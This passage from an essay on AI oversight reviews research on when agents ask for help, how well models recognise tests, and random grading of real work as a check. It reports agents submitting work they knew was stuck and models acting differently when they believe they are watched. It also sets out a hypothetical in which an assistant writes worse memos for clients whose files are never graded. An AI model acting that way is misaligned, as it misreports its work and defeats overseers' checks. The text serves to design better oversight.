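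In a separate test with trivia questions, You and colleagues had an outside rule, instead of the model, apply the inequality to choose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A simpler rule that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question did at least as well. The outside rule therefore gained by accounting correctly for the points each choice could lose, and knowing which answers the model doubted added nothing.

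Training also helped, cutting three models' expected point losses from bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions. But the trained models became less consistent. They were more likely to change their decision when the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting the expert shifted together but left the expected score the same.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a more careful rule. A weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands over to a stronger model when that is worthwhile. The guarantee depends on the estimate being calibrated, and the paper does not settle whether the signals from current models are good enough.

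### Noticing that something is missing

The quiz always gave the model the option to ask, but an agent doing real work first has to notice that it lacks information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 database and software tasks in which annotators had hidden or made unclear three to five essential facts. One task asked for a count of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only when asked about it.

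| Model | Gaps it asked about, database tasks | Gaps it asked about, software tasks | Database tasks solved with all the facts | Database tasks solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 24% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 27% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 35% | 91% | 39% |

(A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.)

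The agents failed to ask about 39% to 86% of the facts they needed. The GPT models usually carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude noticed the problem more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward for the share of missing facts it found. It improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks. A useful question earns its reward at once, so the model doesn't learn only that asking lowers its score. But the designers could reward useful questions only because they had hidden the facts themselves, whereas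 the law firm doesn't know in advance which grades will teach its assistant something.

### A clarification is not a grade

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions of real use, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

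The study doesn't measure how often the agent should have asked and didn't, but people's reasons for interrupting it are indirect evidence. The most common reason they gave, in 32% of cases as classified by Claude, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of those cases the agent could presumably have asked first.

The agent most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also commonly stopped because a request was vague, credentials were missing or an action needed approval. None of these common reasons was a request to grade finished work, though test results come closest to a reward because they can show whether the work succeeded.

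When an assistant asks for a clarification, it learns what the client wants before it writes the memo, which can raise that memo's score. A grade arrives after the memo is finished, so it can help only with later ones. Ordinary training can therefore reward asking for clarifications more directly than asking for grades. Asking for a grade may also lower the assistant's recorded score by exposing bad work, which asking for a clarification doesn't do. So even if these studies show that an agent asks good questions about its instructions, it might still never ask how well it did.

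### Recognising a test

How well an overseer's checks work depends on whether the model can tell it is being checked. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model several questions about where a record came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model.

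The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from GDPval, the benchmark of paid work, it almost always classified the tasks as practical work, but when they asked where the same tasks came from, it usually identified them as a test.

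These scores show what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they notice on their own. But models also say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about the evaluation and its graders also increased across successive versions of one line of OpenAI models.

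Recognising a check matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning that didn't reward scheming still made models' behaviour depend more on whether they thought someone was overseeing them.

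### What choosing afterwards protects against

None of this shows that a model can predict a lottery. Li and colleagues measured whether models could tell tests from real work, but under a query floor the graded cases are real work. Even an assistant that is good at spotting tests can't predict a draw that hasn't happened yet and doesn't depend on the work.

Choosing which memos to grade after they are written removes clues that come from the selection. Even if the assistant knows exactly how the lottery works, it can't use that knowledge to tell which memos will be graded, though it may still decide that a 4% risk is worth taking.

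But the assistant may be able to work out which memos could be drawn for grading. Suppose one client in five forbids the firm to share its files with a grader, so the lawyer draws her 40 memos at random from the 800 written for other clients. An assistant that learned this, from a confidentiality notice or from never receiving a grade on such files, could write memos worth 8 for most clients and 5 for the confidential ones. The grades would average 8, but the true average across all the memos would be 7.4. Drawing more memos from the same 800 wouldn't reveal the difference, so she would have to find someone with permission to grade a few of the confidential ones.

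The same thing can happen within a single piece of work. If the firm keeps only finished memos, she can't learn from a later draw which databases the assistant searched or what it did with a client's password. An agent could learn that only its final answers are graded. To check the intermediate steps as well, the firm would have to record them before it knew which cases it would examine.

An overseer can partly test for such gaps by applying Li and colleagues' method to her own lottery. After a year, she could show the model its 1,000 memos without the grades and ask which ones she had graded. A model with no useful clue would usually have an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59. A model that knew only that confidential files never get grades would score about 0.60, so 40 graded memos would barely be enough to detect even this large a gap. These figures are calculations, not results from the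 study. The test also assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has yet verified for questions of this kind.

### Which arrangement the findings favour

Language models' ability to judge their own success, which agent-chosen queries need, doesn't seem to be improving as steadily as their ability to recognise tests, which spoils staged tests. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling their successes from their failures, although Claude models were an exception. Li and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising tests in every closed family they examined.

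| Finding | What it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| On long coding tasks, confidence barely separates successes from failures | A query floor, rather than agent-chosen queries alone | Strongly for the agents tested, less so for short questions |
| A weak confidence signal can still find more poor work than chance | Extra requests from the agent above the floor | Weakly, because it rests on arithmetic |
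| An outside rule beat the models' own decisions to ask | A rule outside the agent that decides when to ask | Moderately, because the help was an answer, not a reward |
| Training improves how models ask | Extra requests from the agent above the floor | Weakly, because it covered answers and clarifications |
| Models can often recognise tests | Random grades on real work, rather than staged tests | Strongly against relying on staged tests, but it doesn't show how well a lottery works |
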